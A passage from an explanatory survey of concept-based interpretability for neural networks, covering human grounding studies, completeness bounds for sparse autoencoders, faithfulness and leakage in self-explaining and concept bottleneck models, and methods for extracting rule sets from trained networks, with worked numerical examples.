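The same paper reports a study in which 72 participants each answered 18 questions, half about LCBM and half about BotCL. The questions took three forms. In the first, participants saw five images and had to find the one that did not belong to the concept. In the second, they saw four images of a concept and chose another to complete the set. In the third, they named the concept in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern".

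Participants found the odd image up to 25% more often for LCBM than for BotCL, and chose the right completing image up to 64% more often. Different people also gave the same LCBM concept names that were closer in meaning, as scored by a language model. These results are better evidence of grounding than any correlation with labels, because people had to recognise the concepts without help.

The study did not include the SENN, so it provides no direct evidence about the original design. The questions also used the images that activate each concept most strongly. People may agree that these images all show coral, for example, even if the concept also responds more weakly to many other things. A concept that simply detects one class would easily pass all three kinds of question. A harder test would be to show people a new image and ask them to predict the concept's value.

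### Reconstructing a trained model's internal numbers

Methods that explain an already trained classifier can reconstruct its internal numbers instead of the image, often with a sparse autoencoder. The encoder computes each concept's value as a weighted sum of the internal numbers plus a constant, and replaces negative results with zero. The decoder multiplies each concept's fixed direction by its value and adds the results to reconstruct the internal numbers. A sparsity penalty keeps most concepts at zero. Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders of this kind on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

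The change of target matters because the classifier uses the internal numbers to produce its output. If concepts can reconstruct those numbers well, the output should change little when the reconstruction replaces them. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, from September 2026, makes this precise.

Split the trained classifier into two parts. The first part turns an input into internal numbers z, and the second part, called the head, turns z into the output. The concept encoder computes concept values from z, and the decoder turns them into a reconstruction ẑ. The paper compares three errors, each a root-mean-square average over the inputs:

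- The reconstruction error is the distance between z and ẑ.
- The fidelity error is the distance between the head's outputs for z and for ẑ.
- The completeness error is the lowest error with which any function at all could compute the classifier's output from the concept values.

The main assumption is that the head is not infinitely steep: there is a constant K such that its output never changes by more than K times the change in z. Ordinary network layers satisfy this. The result is then

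completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ K × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because feeding the concepts through the decoder and then the head is one way to compute the output from them, so the best way can't be worse. The second follows from the definition of K, since the head receives ẑ instead of z. For example, if K is 4 and the reconstruction error is 0.5, some function of the concepts can reproduce the outputs with an error of at most 2.

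The guarantee holds however the encoder and decoder were trained, but it covers only the inputs over which the errors are averaged. A low error on one set of photographs therefore gives no guarantee for a different kind of photograph.

The researchers tested how much the bound overstates the fidelity error, using a ResNet-50 image classifier, 25,000 ImageNet photographs and five ways of finding between 5 and 50 concepts. When they reconstructed the numbers just before the final layer, the error was about a quarter of the bound. When they reconstructed the numbers one step earlier, before the network averages them over the positions in the image, it was about a tenth, partly because errors at different positions cancel out in the average. At both points, most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the head's output. Replacing the decoder and original head with new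 heads trained on the concept values reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%.

The bound is much less useful for a SENN that reconstructs its input. In that case, z is the image itself and the head is the entire classifier, so K has to allow for the steepness of every layer. The SENN's exact sum also doesn't make its concepts complete. The relevance scores depend on the image too, so the concepts alone may be unable to reproduce the output.

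### Why a complete set of concepts can still be unreadable

The bound concerns how much information the concepts contain, but people also need to be able to recognise the concepts. An encoder that copied all 2,048 internal numbers of the ResNet-50 would have no reconstruction error and no completeness error, but it would explain nothing. Mixing the concepts in a way that a decoder can undo can make a readable set unreadable without changing the completeness error.

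A low completeness error doesn't require good reconstruction. If the concepts are the classifier's own class totals, as in the class-score shortcut, they reproduce its output perfectly and get the best possible completeness error, although no decoder could recover the internal numbers from them.

Reducing the reconstruction error can also make the concepts harder to read. Principal component analysis, one of the five methods in the test, finds the directions in which the data vary most. No method with the same number of concepts and a decoder that only adds up fixed directions can achieve a lower squared error on the data used for fitting. A sparse autoencoder of this kind can at best equal it, and its sparsity penalty, meant to make the concepts easier to read, tends to raise the error.

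*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* leaves the meaning of the concepts to be tested separately. It cites results from SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders in language models, where better scores on the usual proxy measures did not always bring better results in practical tests of interpretability.

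## Do the relevance scores show what the prediction depends on?

Even when a user recognises every concept, the explanation can mislead if the relevance scores don't reflect what the prediction depends on. Scores that do reflect this are called faithful. In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether the SENN's scores were faithful by removing one concept at a time.

### The faithfulness test

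In one test, researchers set a single concept's relevance score to zero for a given input, which deletes that concept's term from the sum used to make the prediction. They recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, repeated this for each concept, and correlated the falls with the scores. A high correlation means that removing the concepts with high scores tends to lower the probability most.

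In the worked example of an image classified as a 7 rather than a 9, the probability of "7" was 0.73. Removing each concept from both class totals gives these results:

| Concept removed | Score for "7" | New probability of "7" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 2.0 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Closed loop | −1.0 | 0.82 | −0.09 |
| Crossbar | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The correlation between the scores and the falls is 0.97.

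Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran the test on handwritten digits with learned concepts and on small tabular datasets, where they compared the SENN with LIME and SHAP. They published the correlations only as plots, and they count the results among the advantages of self-explaining models.

But the additive form almost guarantees a good result, because removing concept i lowers the class total by exactly θᵢhᵢ, whatever the networks have learned. The correlation can still be below 1 because the test uses the scores θᵢ instead of the products θᵢhᵢ, and because the probability also depends on the other classes' totals. Neither reason has much to do with whether the explanation is informative.

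The scores F(x)h(x)/‖h(x)‖² from the section on stability, which make an opaque classifier F look like a SENN, can therefore pass the correlation test. If the concept values and F's totals are the same as in the worked example (1.65 for "7" and 0.65 for "9"), the correlation is above 0.99, slightly higher than for the original model.

Comparisons with other methods are also difficult. An ordinary network has no separate term to delete, so a tester has to replace the feature, for example with a black pixel, and rerun the whole network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider deletion more reliable because it removes exactly one feature. But deletion leaves the other scores unchanged, whereas replacement can affect computations throughout the network, so the two procedures measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that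 even tests that all change the input can rank the same explanations differently.

### Removing a term and changing a concept

Deleting a term shows how much of the total came from that term, but a user may want to know whether the answer would change if the digit had no crossbar. That requires erasing the crossbar from the image and running the model again, which would change the concept's value and could also change the relevance scores.

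Suppose the scores depend on the image only through the concepts, so that θ is a function of h. The class total is then the sum of the products θⱼ(h)hⱼ, and by the product rule its rate of change with concept i is

∂f/∂hᵢ = θᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼ ∂θⱼ/∂hᵢ

The first term is the relevance score the user sees. The second is the effect concept i has by changing the scores, including its own.

The two terms can have opposite signs. For example, a model might have two concepts, a diagonal stroke (h₁) and a crossbar (h₂). For the class "7", the crossbar's score is always 1 and the stroke's score is 3 − 2h₂, so the stroke counts for less when there is a crossbar. The table compares an image with a faint crossbar to the same image with the crossbar erased.

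| | With crossbar | Crossbar erased |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke value | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Crossbar value | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Stroke score | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Stroke contribution | 2.34 | 2.70 |
| Crossbar contribution | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Total for "7" | 2.54 | 2.70 |

According to the explanation, the crossbar added 0.20 to the total for "7", but removing it would have raised the total by 0.16. The formula gives the same answer. The crossbar's score is 1, but its total effect is 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8 per unit.

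The faithfulness test would not detect this, because deleting the crossbar's term lowers the total to 2.34, as expected from its positive score. Users of a concept bottleneck model can correct a concept's value by hand. Doing that here would also give 2.34, because the relevance network computes the scores from the unchanged image.

In the attack by Zheng and colleagues, a SENN still predicted "9" when its concept values resembled those of a 2, which suggests that this difference matters in trained models. Deleting terms from the sum would not have shown how little the prediction depended on those values.

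### The unexplained relevance network

The second term in the formula comes from the relevance network, which is opaque, so the explanation gives the scores but not the reasons for them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola answer this objection with the stability penalty, which is meant to shrink the second term. The penalty does this only indirectly for learned concepts, because it multiplies the term by the rates at which the concepts change with the pixels.

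In the example, training could reduce the penalty by making the stroke's score depend less on the crossbar. If the stroke's score were 3 − 0.5h₂, the crossbar's total effect would be 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. This would still differ from the crossbar's score of 1, but it would have the same sign.

But the penalty can be low even when the second term is large. For example, if an image clearly has no crossbar, changing one pixel may hardly affect the crossbar's value, so the penalty is small however strongly the scores would react to a real crossbar. The penalty also covers only tiny changes to the image, and drawing or erasing a crossbar is a large change.

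### Concepts that carry extra information

Even if a relevance score correctly shows how the prediction depends on the value of a concept that a user calls "crossbar", the explanation is misleading if that value records more than the crossbar. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's value carries information about the class that the concept's name does not suggest. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male". In an extreme case, the concepts copy an opaque classifier's class scores.

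Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration with concept bottleneck models in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both labels were "no" for every image, so they gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. But a second network that received only the two predicted probabilities told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

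The exact probabilities contained the extra information. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than one that looks nothing like it, so the two probabilities help to show what the digit looks like. The first network had finished training before the second one started, so it was not trained to help predict odd and even digits, but its probabilities still leaked this information.

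Leakage can be worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used artificial data in which the answer depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts. They labelled only two of them and trained all parts of the model together. The model predicted the answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), although a network given the true labels for those two concepts reached only 0.875. The model's values for the two labelled concepts also contained information about the third. Adding an unlabelled concept to hold the missing information did not stop the leakage.

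### How to measure leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For a concept with true label c and predicted value ĉ, and a class y, their concepts-task leakage score is

max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

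Here I is mutual information, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before anything else is known. With two equally common classes, H(y) is 1 bit. If a concept's true label provides 0.2 bits of information about the class and its predicted value provides 0.7, the leakage score is 0.5. A model's score is the average over its concepts.

Leakage can occur without lowering ordinary accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial images of shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the classes perfectly. The only difference was that the concept labels had ten times as much weight in training the first model. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, the first model remained perfect, but the second model's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Its final layers relied on information in the predicted values that the true labels don't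 contain.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 for the bird photographs. An earlier measure of leakage correlated less strongly on every dataset, and its correlation was close to zero on skin lesions. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for concept bottleneck models, uses the new score.

A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for another design, ECBM. The second score is low because ECBM predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

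The score also requires true concept labels, which a SENN that learns its own concepts doesn't have. But one cause of leakage that Parisini and colleagues identify may still apply to it. When the final layer was too simple for the task, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons, because the models encoded the complexity that the layer lacked in their concepts. A strong stability penalty makes the SENN's final step behave more like a linear model. This could make the relevance scores reflect the concept values more accurately, but the concepts could match their names less closely.

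*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. With only 22 labelled concepts for the bird photographs, a model without leakage classified 47.6% correctly, while a model with another 500 unlabelled values reached 73.3%. The second model was also trained to predict well when given the true concept labels, and it responded well when a user corrected its concepts. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts for each bird species.

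This is a good argument for using such a model, but the model's explanation is still incomplete. The 22 concepts can't account for the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy, so a user needs to know how much of each prediction comes from the unlabelled values. This model makes that possible by keeping those values separate from the concepts. When the extra information is mixed into a concept called "young", the user can't tell it is there.

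### Training a network to rely on the right concepts

A designer can train for faithfulness instead of testing it after training. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Causal Concept Wrapper Network, or CCW-Net. CCW-Net converts the internal numbers of an already trained network into one list of numbers (a vector) for each labelled concept. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can show how the concept appears. A small final network computes the output from these vectors alone.

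Three losses push the output to depend on the concepts that are present:

- Necessity: an absent concept should have no effect. The training program replaces its vector with one typical of the concept when present, and penalises any change in the output.
- Sufficiency: the present concepts should be enough. Their separate contributions, each measured with all other concepts switched off, should add up to the correct output.
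- Independence: the concepts should not interact. The separate contributions of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect.

An optional fourth loss stops the prediction from depending on only one of the concepts present. The necessity loss has a strange effect on "what if" questions, because it trains the model to give the same output for an aircraft that is not climbing even when the vector for "climb" is switched on.

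Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net on three tasks: following another aircraft in a simulator, driving in a video game, and classifying the bird photographs. For the two control tasks, they swapped concept vectors between similar situations with different concept labels and measured how much each swap changed the output. The table shows the share of the total effect that came from concepts labelled as present.

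| Task | CCW-Net | Same architecture without the losses | Earlier wrapper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |

The earlier network did no better than if the effect had been spread evenly across the concepts, given that two of the four aircraft concepts and one of the three driving concepts are present at a time. Most of CCW-Net's improvement came from its architecture. The losses added 6.4 percentage points on the aircraft task and 2.3 on the driving task, and the driving gain is well within the variation between training runs.

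The bird results are not evidence about the losses, because Rountree and colleagues did not use the losses in that experiment. They switched off one concept at a time and found that concepts present in the input accounted for 91.3% of the effect in CCW-Net and 41.6% in a concept bottleneck model. This measure suits CCW-Net's architecture because an absent concept's vector is already close to zero, so switching it off changes little.

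The best evidence that the losses help comes from a placebo test on the aircraft task, in which Rountree and colleagues added a dummy concept. Without the losses, the dummy concept carried 98.2% of the effect, although the model still predicted the real concepts with about the same accuracy. With the losses, its share fell to 28.2%, which is much better but would still mislead a user about more than a quarter of the effect.

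Greater faithfulness also came with larger errors on the driving task. The version in the table represents each concept with a single number. Its average squared error was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier network, although both could complete the track. A version with 16 numbers per concept reduced the error to 0.0025, but the present concepts' share of the effect fell to 75.3%.

Unlike a SENN, CCW-Net needs concept labels because it can't discover its own concepts. Its designers assume that the labelled concepts cover the main factors behind the output. It can work with few labels, but they have to be correct. In a larger version of the aircraft model, labelling only 10% of the data reduced the present concepts' share from 97.3% to 93.3%. Making 10% of the labels wrong reduced it to 71.6%, while the accuracy of the concept predictions hardly changed.

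## How does a network yield one set of rules for all inputs?

The scores in a SENN's explanation come from a relevance network that nobody can read, so the explanation of one prediction doesn't show what the scores would be for another. A rule set has no such hidden part. For example, the whole classifier for distinguishing 7s from 2s was two rules: an image is a 7 if it has a diagonal stroke and no bottom bar, or if it has a crossbar.

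### The form of a rule set and how to judge one

Each rule joins its conditions with AND, and the set joins its rules with OR, as in *Bayesian rule sets for interpretable classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2016). This form can express any function of true-or-false concepts, because each combination that should give "yes" can have its own rule. But ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, so a rule set is only readable if a few short rules cover the ones that should give "yes".

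When there are several classes, each has its own rules, and an input may satisfy the rules of two classes or of none. The designer therefore has to choose a default class and a way to break ties. A rule list avoids ties by putting the rules in order and applying only the first one that the input satisfies. The third rule, for example, applies only when the first two fail, so the reader has to keep those two in mind.

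Researchers judge rule sets mainly by accuracy (how often the rules give the correct class), fidelity (how often they give the same class as the network they describe), the number of rules, and the number of conditions in each rule. Accuracy and fidelity can differ. If a network with two classes is right on 90 of 100 images and the rules agree with it on 95, the rules could be right on as few as 85 images or as many as 95, depending on how many of the five disagreements are on images the network got wrong.

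Researchers disagree on how long a readable rule set can be. *TT-Sparse* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) puts the limit at about 50 conditions in the whole set, citing experiments with people. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) puts it at about nine for laypeople, based on psychological research on working memory.

### Learning rules directly from data

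The simplest route needs no network. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) collects candidate rules from combinations of conditions that are common in the data, then searches for the subset with the best score. The score rises with correct predictions and falls with the number of rules, their length and their overlap. Finding the best subset is computationally intractable in general, but the score is submodular, meaning that a rule adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. A fast algorithm can therefore guarantee at least two fifths of the best possible score.

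On medical diagnosis, school dropout and bail data, these rule sets came close to the accuracy of random forests, which combine many decision trees. The rule sets had up to 62% fewer rules than rule lists. People answered multiple-choice questions about the models 17% more accurately and 22% faster with a rule set than with a rule list.

The rules left 14% to 22% of cases, depending on the dataset, to the default class or the tie-breaker. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases that no rule covers, with algorithms that guarantee a certain level of coverage. The algorithms' average coverage was more than 2.5 times that of the next best method.

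Direct learning works when the features already mean something, as a patient's age does. For images, a network still has to supply the concepts.

### Extracting rules from a trained network

The second route starts from a trained network. Craven and Shavlik introduced the classic method in 1994. As *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) describes it, a program runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs, and learns rules that reproduce them. This works for any model, but it ignores what the model computes between input and output.

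Other methods, such as DeepRED, look inside the network. DeepRED works backwards one layer at a time, replacing each condition on a layer's values with rules about the layer before. The number of rules can grow rapidly. If a rule has four conditions and each is replaced by three alternative rules, the combinations produce 3⁴ = 81 rules, and the process repeats at the next layer.

ECLAIRE, by Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids this multiplication in two steps:

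1. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's numbers.
2. It takes all the conditions of each such rule together, marks which training inputs satisfy them, and learns rules that predict this mark from the original input.

ECLAIRE's final rule set combines the rules from all layers and predicts by majority vote. Because ECLAIRE replaces a rule's conditions as a whole, its running time grows polynomially with the size of the data and the network, whereas DeepRED's grows exponentially.

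*NN2Rules* (2022) converts an entire network into rules that always agree with it, and reports that the first few capture most of the fidelity. But a network that wasn't trained to be simple may have no short description. *CGXplain* (2023) notes that high-fidelity rule sets often contain thousands of rules, though its own method uses over 80% fewer terms than earlier layer-by-layer methods.

### A network designed for extraction

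The third route therefore changes the network before training. For example, *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) builds its network from AND, OR and NOT operations. Barbiero and colleagues use more ordinary layers and give each class its own network. Each network takes labelled concepts with values between 0 and 1, and they train it to rely on few of them.

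The first layer of each network measures how much it uses each concept. For concept j, it adds up the absolute values of all the weights leading out of that concept and calls the sum γⱼ. It converts the sums into shares that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

The designer chooses the temperature τ. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the shares. The layer then divides every share by the largest one and multiplies each concept's value by its rescaled share.

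Suppose the network for "7" has four concepts and τ is 0.7.

| Concept | γ | Share α | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 2.0 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Bottom bar | 1.9 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Crossbar | 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Thick pen | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The pen's thickness now has hardly any influence. Unlike a SENN's relevance scores, these multipliers depend only on the trained weights, so they are the same for every image.

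To keep the list of concepts short, training adds λ times the entropy of the shares to the classification loss, summed over the classes. The entropy is

H(α) = −Σ αⱼ ln αⱼ

The entropy is 1.39 if four concepts have equal shares, 1.20 in the example, and zero if one concept has the entire share. When the task needs more than one concept, giving one concept the entire share increases the classification loss.

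Barbiero and colleagues compared the entropy penalty with an L1 penalty on the weights. In a small artificial task, the answer was "yes" when exactly one of two features was true. An irrelevant third feature kept a multiplier of about 0.99 with the L1 penalty, but the network discarded it with the entropy penalty.

### From a truth table to a rule

After training, the program drops concepts with multipliers below 0.5, which removes the thick pen. It then turns the remaining concept values and the network's output into "true" or "false", again using 0.5 as the cutoff. An image with a diagonal stroke of 0.9, a bottom bar of 0.1, a crossbar of 0.2 and an output of 0.95 becomes one row of a truth table. The image also gives an AND rule, which serves as its explanation: diagonal stroke AND NOT bottom bar AND NOT crossbar.

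Suppose the data contain all eight combinations, with these outputs:

| Diagonal stroke | Bottom bar | Crossbar | Output for "7" | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | 0.95 | true |
| true | false | true | 0.99 | true |
| false | false | true | 0.81 | true |
| false | true | true | 0.62 | true |
| true | true | true | 0.70 | true |
| true | true | false | 0.04 | false |
| false | true | false | 0.02 | false |
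| false | false | false | 0.30 | false |

Joining the five "true" rows with OR gives five rules with 15 conditions, many of them unnecessary. The first two rows differ only in the crossbar, so the crossbar doesn't matter there and the rows merge into "diagonal stroke AND NOT bottom bar". The four "true" rows with a crossbar cover every combination of the other two concepts, so they merge into "crossbar". This leaves the rule set from the start of the section, with two rules and three conditions. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm is a standard procedure for finding such simplifications systematically.

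Real data rarely contain every combination. If no image had a bottom bar and a crossbar without a diagonal stroke, the fourth row would be missing, and the shortest formula for exactly the other four "true" rows would have three rules of two conditions each. Soegeng and colleagues let the simplification treat missing combinations as true or false, whichever makes the formula shorter. In their networks, this cut the average formula for a unit with six inputs from 19.2 conditions to 7.1. But the network still produces an output for a missing combination, and the shorter formula may produce a different one.

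Barbiero and colleagues also leave out some of the rows that do occur. Their program ranks the AND rules by how many examples each covers, then adds them one at a time as long as accuracy on separate validation data improves. This keeps the class rule short but can leave out a rare combination that the network handles differently.

### How good the extracted rules are

Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: predicting whether intensive-care patients recover, telling electoral democracies from other regimes, telling odd digits from even ones, and identifying 200 bird species. The odd-or-even task used the ten digits as concepts, and the bird task used 108 attributes such as belly colour. The F1 scores in the table measure how well the rules, used on their own, identify the correct classes (100 is perfect).

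| | Intensive care | Democracy | Odd or even | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy of the model (%)* | | | | |
| Entropy-based network | 79.1 | 94.5 | 99.8 | 93.0 |
| Decision tree | 77.5 | 85.6 | 99.8 | 81.6 |
| Ordinary network | 77.8 | 94.5 | 99.7 | 93.1 |
| *Fidelity of the extracted rules (%)* | 79.1 | 90.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| *F1 score of the rules* | | | | |
| Entropy-based network | 66.9 | 89.9 | 99.6 | 95.2 |
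| Decision tree | 69.2 | 85.5 | 99.7 | 89.4 |
| Bayesian rule list | 70.6 | 91.2 | 99.8 | 96.0 |
| *Length of the rules in terms* | | | | |
| Entropy-based network | 3.5 | 3.1 | 50.0 | 3.7 |
| Decision tree | 66.6 | 30.2 | 47.5 | 45.9 |
| Bayesian rule list | 57.7 | 145.7 | 1,352.3 | 8.9 |

The network was as accurate as an ordinary one and clearly more accurate than the decision tree on two tasks, although Barbiero and colleagues had limited the trees' height to keep their rules short. But these results measure the network's predictions, not the extracted rules that a user reads. The rule list had slightly higher F1 scores than the extracted rules on all four tasks. The extracted rules were much shorter, except on the odd-or-even task, where the tree's were about as long. On the bird task, training the network and extracting its rules took less than three minutes, compared with about three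 days for the rule list.

Some of the rules are easy to check, such as the one that defines a yellow-headed blackbird as a bird with a yellow forehead whose primary colour is black. The rule for odd digits has 50 terms because it lists each of the five odd digits together with the absence of the other nine digits. If exactly one digit concept is true for every image, the five-term rule "one OR three OR five OR seven OR nine" would be equivalent.

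The intensive-care rules are the least reliable. They disagree with the network on about a fifth of the patients, so a doctor who relied on them would often misread the network's reasoning. The program also extracts the rule for each outcome separately, so a patient can satisfy both rules or neither. In one run, the first rule predicted recovery if the record showed no liver disease, stroke or malignancy. The second predicted no recovery if the record showed a malignancy, or if the patient was old and had an abnormal first-day value for intravenous fluids. A younger patient with only liver disease satisfies neither rule, while an old patient with none of the three illnesses but an abnormal fluid value satisfies both.

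The rules also vary with the training data. When Barbiero and colleagues repeated the training on different parts of the data, the consistency of the concepts in the rules was 29% for intensive care, compared with 40% for decision trees, and 36% for the birds, compared with 21%. A rule set may therefore describe one trained network well without being the only plausible account of the task.

### What rounding loses

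An OR of ANDs needs concepts that are true or false, but the network receives values in between. Barbiero and colleagues point out that rounding can make different inputs look the same. For example, concept values of (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (false, true). If the network outputs "yes" for one and "no" for the other, no rule over the rounded concepts can match both outputs. They suggest splitting such a concept into finer ones, like a faint crossbar and a strong one, but this makes the rules longer.

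Rounding also hides leakage. In the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the exact probabilities of "is a 4" and "is a 5" helped a network distinguish odd digits from even ones. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts would presumably round to "false" for nearly every image, and a rule set could not reproduce the network's predictions. The rule set's low fidelity would at least be a sign to the user that there was leakage.

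For measurements such as age or blood pressure, the designer has to choose the cut-off points before training, and the network can't change them afterwards. Soegeng and colleagues list this among their method's limitations.

### Rules over concepts that nobody supplied

Rule extraction is harder when the concepts have no labels. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, dealt with this problem for graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. Their method, GLGExplainer, explains a network that has already been trained:

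1. An existing post-hoc method picks out the parts of each graph that mattered most for its prediction.
2. A second graph network turns each part into a list of ten numbers and assigns it to the nearest of a few learned prototypes. These prototypes are the concepts.
3. An entropy-based network receives the list of concepts present in each graph, learns to imitate the original network's predictions, and supplies the rules.

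Azzolin and colleagues removed the entropy penalty because the prototypes already limited the number of concepts. They tested the method on 1,000 artificial graphs, 4,337 molecules, and records of face-to-face contacts in a hospital, where the task was to tell doctors from nurses.

| | Artificial graphs | Molecules | Hospital contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Fidelity | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
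| Accuracy of the rules | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Purity of the concepts | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Here, fidelity measures how well the imitating network matches the original. Purity is the share of a concept's examples that have that concept's most common label, so it shows whether the examples are mostly one kind of structure.

Each artificial graph could contain a house, a grid and a wheel, and belonged to class 1 if it had exactly two of these. The extracted rules also assigned graphs with all three shapes to class 1. This reproduced a mistake by the original network, which had misclassified every such graph in its training data. An explanation of a typical graph would not have shown this mistake.

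The same example shows a weakness of learned concepts. One of the six concepts grouped parts that contained at least two shapes. Such parts occurred only in class 1, and one of the rules was that this concept is present. This is close to the class-score shortcut, because the concept largely restates the answer. Azzolin and colleagues made the rule informative by looking at the examples and rewriting the concept as a combination of shapes. For the molecules, the rule for those that cause mutations reduced to a single concept, the chemical group NO₂. That agrees with known chemistry, but with a fidelity of 0.81, it can't be all the original network had learned.

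These experiments also suggest that it is better to round during training than afterwards. GLGExplainer assigns each part to exactly one prototype during training, so the imitating network never receives intermediate values. Without this step, the network still imitated the original well, but the extracted rules were less than half as faithful. A network trained on intermediate values may depend on them, in which case rounding afterwards discards information it uses.

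### Rules with weights

Recent rule learners are trained with gradients, as neural networks are, and many also attach weights to their rules. In TT-Sparse, each unit selects a few true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" if their weighted sum is high enough. Because each unit has so few inputs, a program can list every combination of their values and convert the unit into an OR of ANDs. The final layer adds up weighted rules and weighted single features.

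Soegeng and colleagues, all affiliated with a company that uses TT-Sparse commercially, tested the method on 28 datasets. It predicted heart disease with an AUC of 0.931 using 11 conditions, compared with 0.924 for a leading opaque network. But on ten of the 14 tasks with two classes, the reported model had more than 50 conditions, above the limit they cite for readable rules.

The strongest results on standard collections of tabular data come from FLARE, which Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez published in November 2026 in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*. FLARE reduces the loss from rounding by letting a condition be partly true. For example, a 27-year-old can count as "young" to a degree of 0.92, and a rule whose only condition is "age is young" then contributes 92% of its points. If a rule has several conditions, FLARE multiplies their degrees to get the degree to which the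 rule holds. Each class's score is a constant plus the points from all the rules, and FLARE predicts the class with the highest score.

The table gives average F1 scores over 42 datasets. The comparison did not include TT-Sparse.

| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees (three versions) | 78.7–78.8 |
| Random forest | 77.8 |
| FLARE | 77.7 |
| FLARE, small version | 74.0 |
| Decision tree (CART) | 73.5 |
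| Best earlier gradient-trained rule learner (RRL) | 70.0 |

FLARE was the first of the gradient-trained rule learners in this comparison to beat an ordinary decision tree. Using concepts that a network predicted from bird photographs, it scored 43.9, compared with 43.6 for the linear layer that concept bottleneck models normally use and 38.5 for the next best rule-based method.

The full version averages eight models with 120 rules each and can contain up to 960 rules. The small version has about 33 rules with an average of 1.4 conditions each, or roughly 46 conditions in total, just under the limit of 50. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez have not measured whether people understand the rules or whether repeated training produces the same ones.

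Most of the accuracy came from the rule weights. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez fixed a collection of random rules and trained only their weights, the model was more accurate than every published gradient-trained rule learner they tested. A plain OR of ANDs has no weights, which may be one reason short rule sets are often less accurate. Weights make a rule set harder to use, because one satisfied rule no longer determines the answer and the reader has to add up points, as with a SENN. But FLARE's rules and points are the same for every input, so a reader can still inspect the whole model in advance.

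## What is gained and lost with an explanation per input instead of one rule set?

People can read a short rule set before using it, but they can't do this with a SENN. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accepted this because a model simple on all inputs at once would have to sacrifice capacity, the range of patterns it can learn.

### The argument over capacity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the choice between interpretability and performance "a false dichotomy", because a model can be complex overall and still behave simply around each input.

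Rudin also denies that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, but she recommends models that people can read as a whole. When the features are already meaningful, complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and retraining.

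She also gives a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret commercial algorithm, which uses more than 130 factors.

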